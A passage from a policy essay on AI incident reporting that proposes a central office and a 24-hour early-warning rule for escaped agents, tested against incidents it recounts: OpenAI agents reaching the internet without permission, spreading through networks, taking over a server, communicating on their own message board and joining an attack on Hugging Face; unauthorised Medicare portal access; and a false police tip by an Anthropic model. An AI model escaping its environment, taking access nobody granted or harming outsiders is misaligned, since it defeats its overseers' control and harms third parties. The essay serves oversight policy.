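Those reports need to go to a central technical office that receives them from all the large developers and from platforms and victims, in enough detail to compare cases. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that under NIS2 authorities compile anonymised totals every three months and it reports its findings every six. Such totals could not have connected OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. Making that connection required technical traces of the kind included in the second report under NIS2 or DORA. DORA also requires authorities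 to share the details of major incidents with one another without anonymising them.

In the EU, the AI Office is the obvious candidate for the common recipient because the Commission already receives both streams of AI reports. The choice is less settled in the United States. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A federal office could therefore become the common recipient without a new state law. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state might stop receiving incident reports unless the federal office shared them.

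Gomez and colleagues leave open whether a regulator, an independent intermediary or the developers themselves should combine the data. Developers could start soonest, but a developer-only group would lack the evidence from victims and could not order anyone to act. Companies might tell an independent intermediary more, since they fear it less than a regulator, but it would need a duty to pass on any case that met the mandatory trigger. Whichever body combines the data will hold descriptions of unrepaired flaws in many companies' systems, so it needs strong security and strict limits on who can read the files.

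A recipient should also have to forward reports that belong elsewhere. In the ten-incident test, a case about military targeting systems was discarded because existing regulation excludes military uses, although it was potentially the most severe of the ten. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" route for such cases. For incidents that cross borders, they suggest that countries report their response capacity in advance, as 196 states do each year for health emergencies under 35 indicators. An office that must decide within hours whether another country needs help should already know whether that country has a response team.

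### Running the walkthrough again

With these choices made, a draft rule for escaped agents might read as follows:

*A developer must send the central office an early warning within 24 hours after any member of its staff confirms that an AI agent in training, testing or internal use has reached a system outside its recorded environment, or has gained access rights that nobody gave it.*

Applied to the Hugging Face attack, the rule would have required a warning at three points.

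| What OpenAI staff had found | Early warning due | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on the internet without permission, around 26 May | 27 May | 45 days |
| Agents moving through the network, 27 June | 28 June | 13 days |
| Agents in control of a server, 5 July | 6 July | 5 days |

All three dates fall before 9 July, the latest useful moment in the example. The words "any member of its staff" matter because OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board in early July. An early warning would not have named Hugging Face as a target, so the office could have told likely victims only what kind of attack to expect.

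The rule would help less in the case of Australia's Medicare portal. If OpenAI discovered the access on 26 August, the warning would have been due the next day. That is two weeks before the company told the government, but still 70 days after the event. Only a duty to search the records could shorten that 70-day delay.

The threshold's current wording would miss Anthropic's false police tip, because the model was working on public web pages as intended and so never left its environment. The threshold could also cover any action on an outside system that the agent's instructions did not authorise. It would then include the 20 visa applications too, which the developer could report together because they share a cause.

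The wider wording would also catch harmless events, such as an agent that sends an empty contact form. Companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, about two a week, which an office could easily read. The number under this rule would be higher, because companies had no duty to look for such cases or disclose them. After six months the office would know what share of warnings had led to action, and could use it as a first estimate of *p* when it reviewed the threshold.
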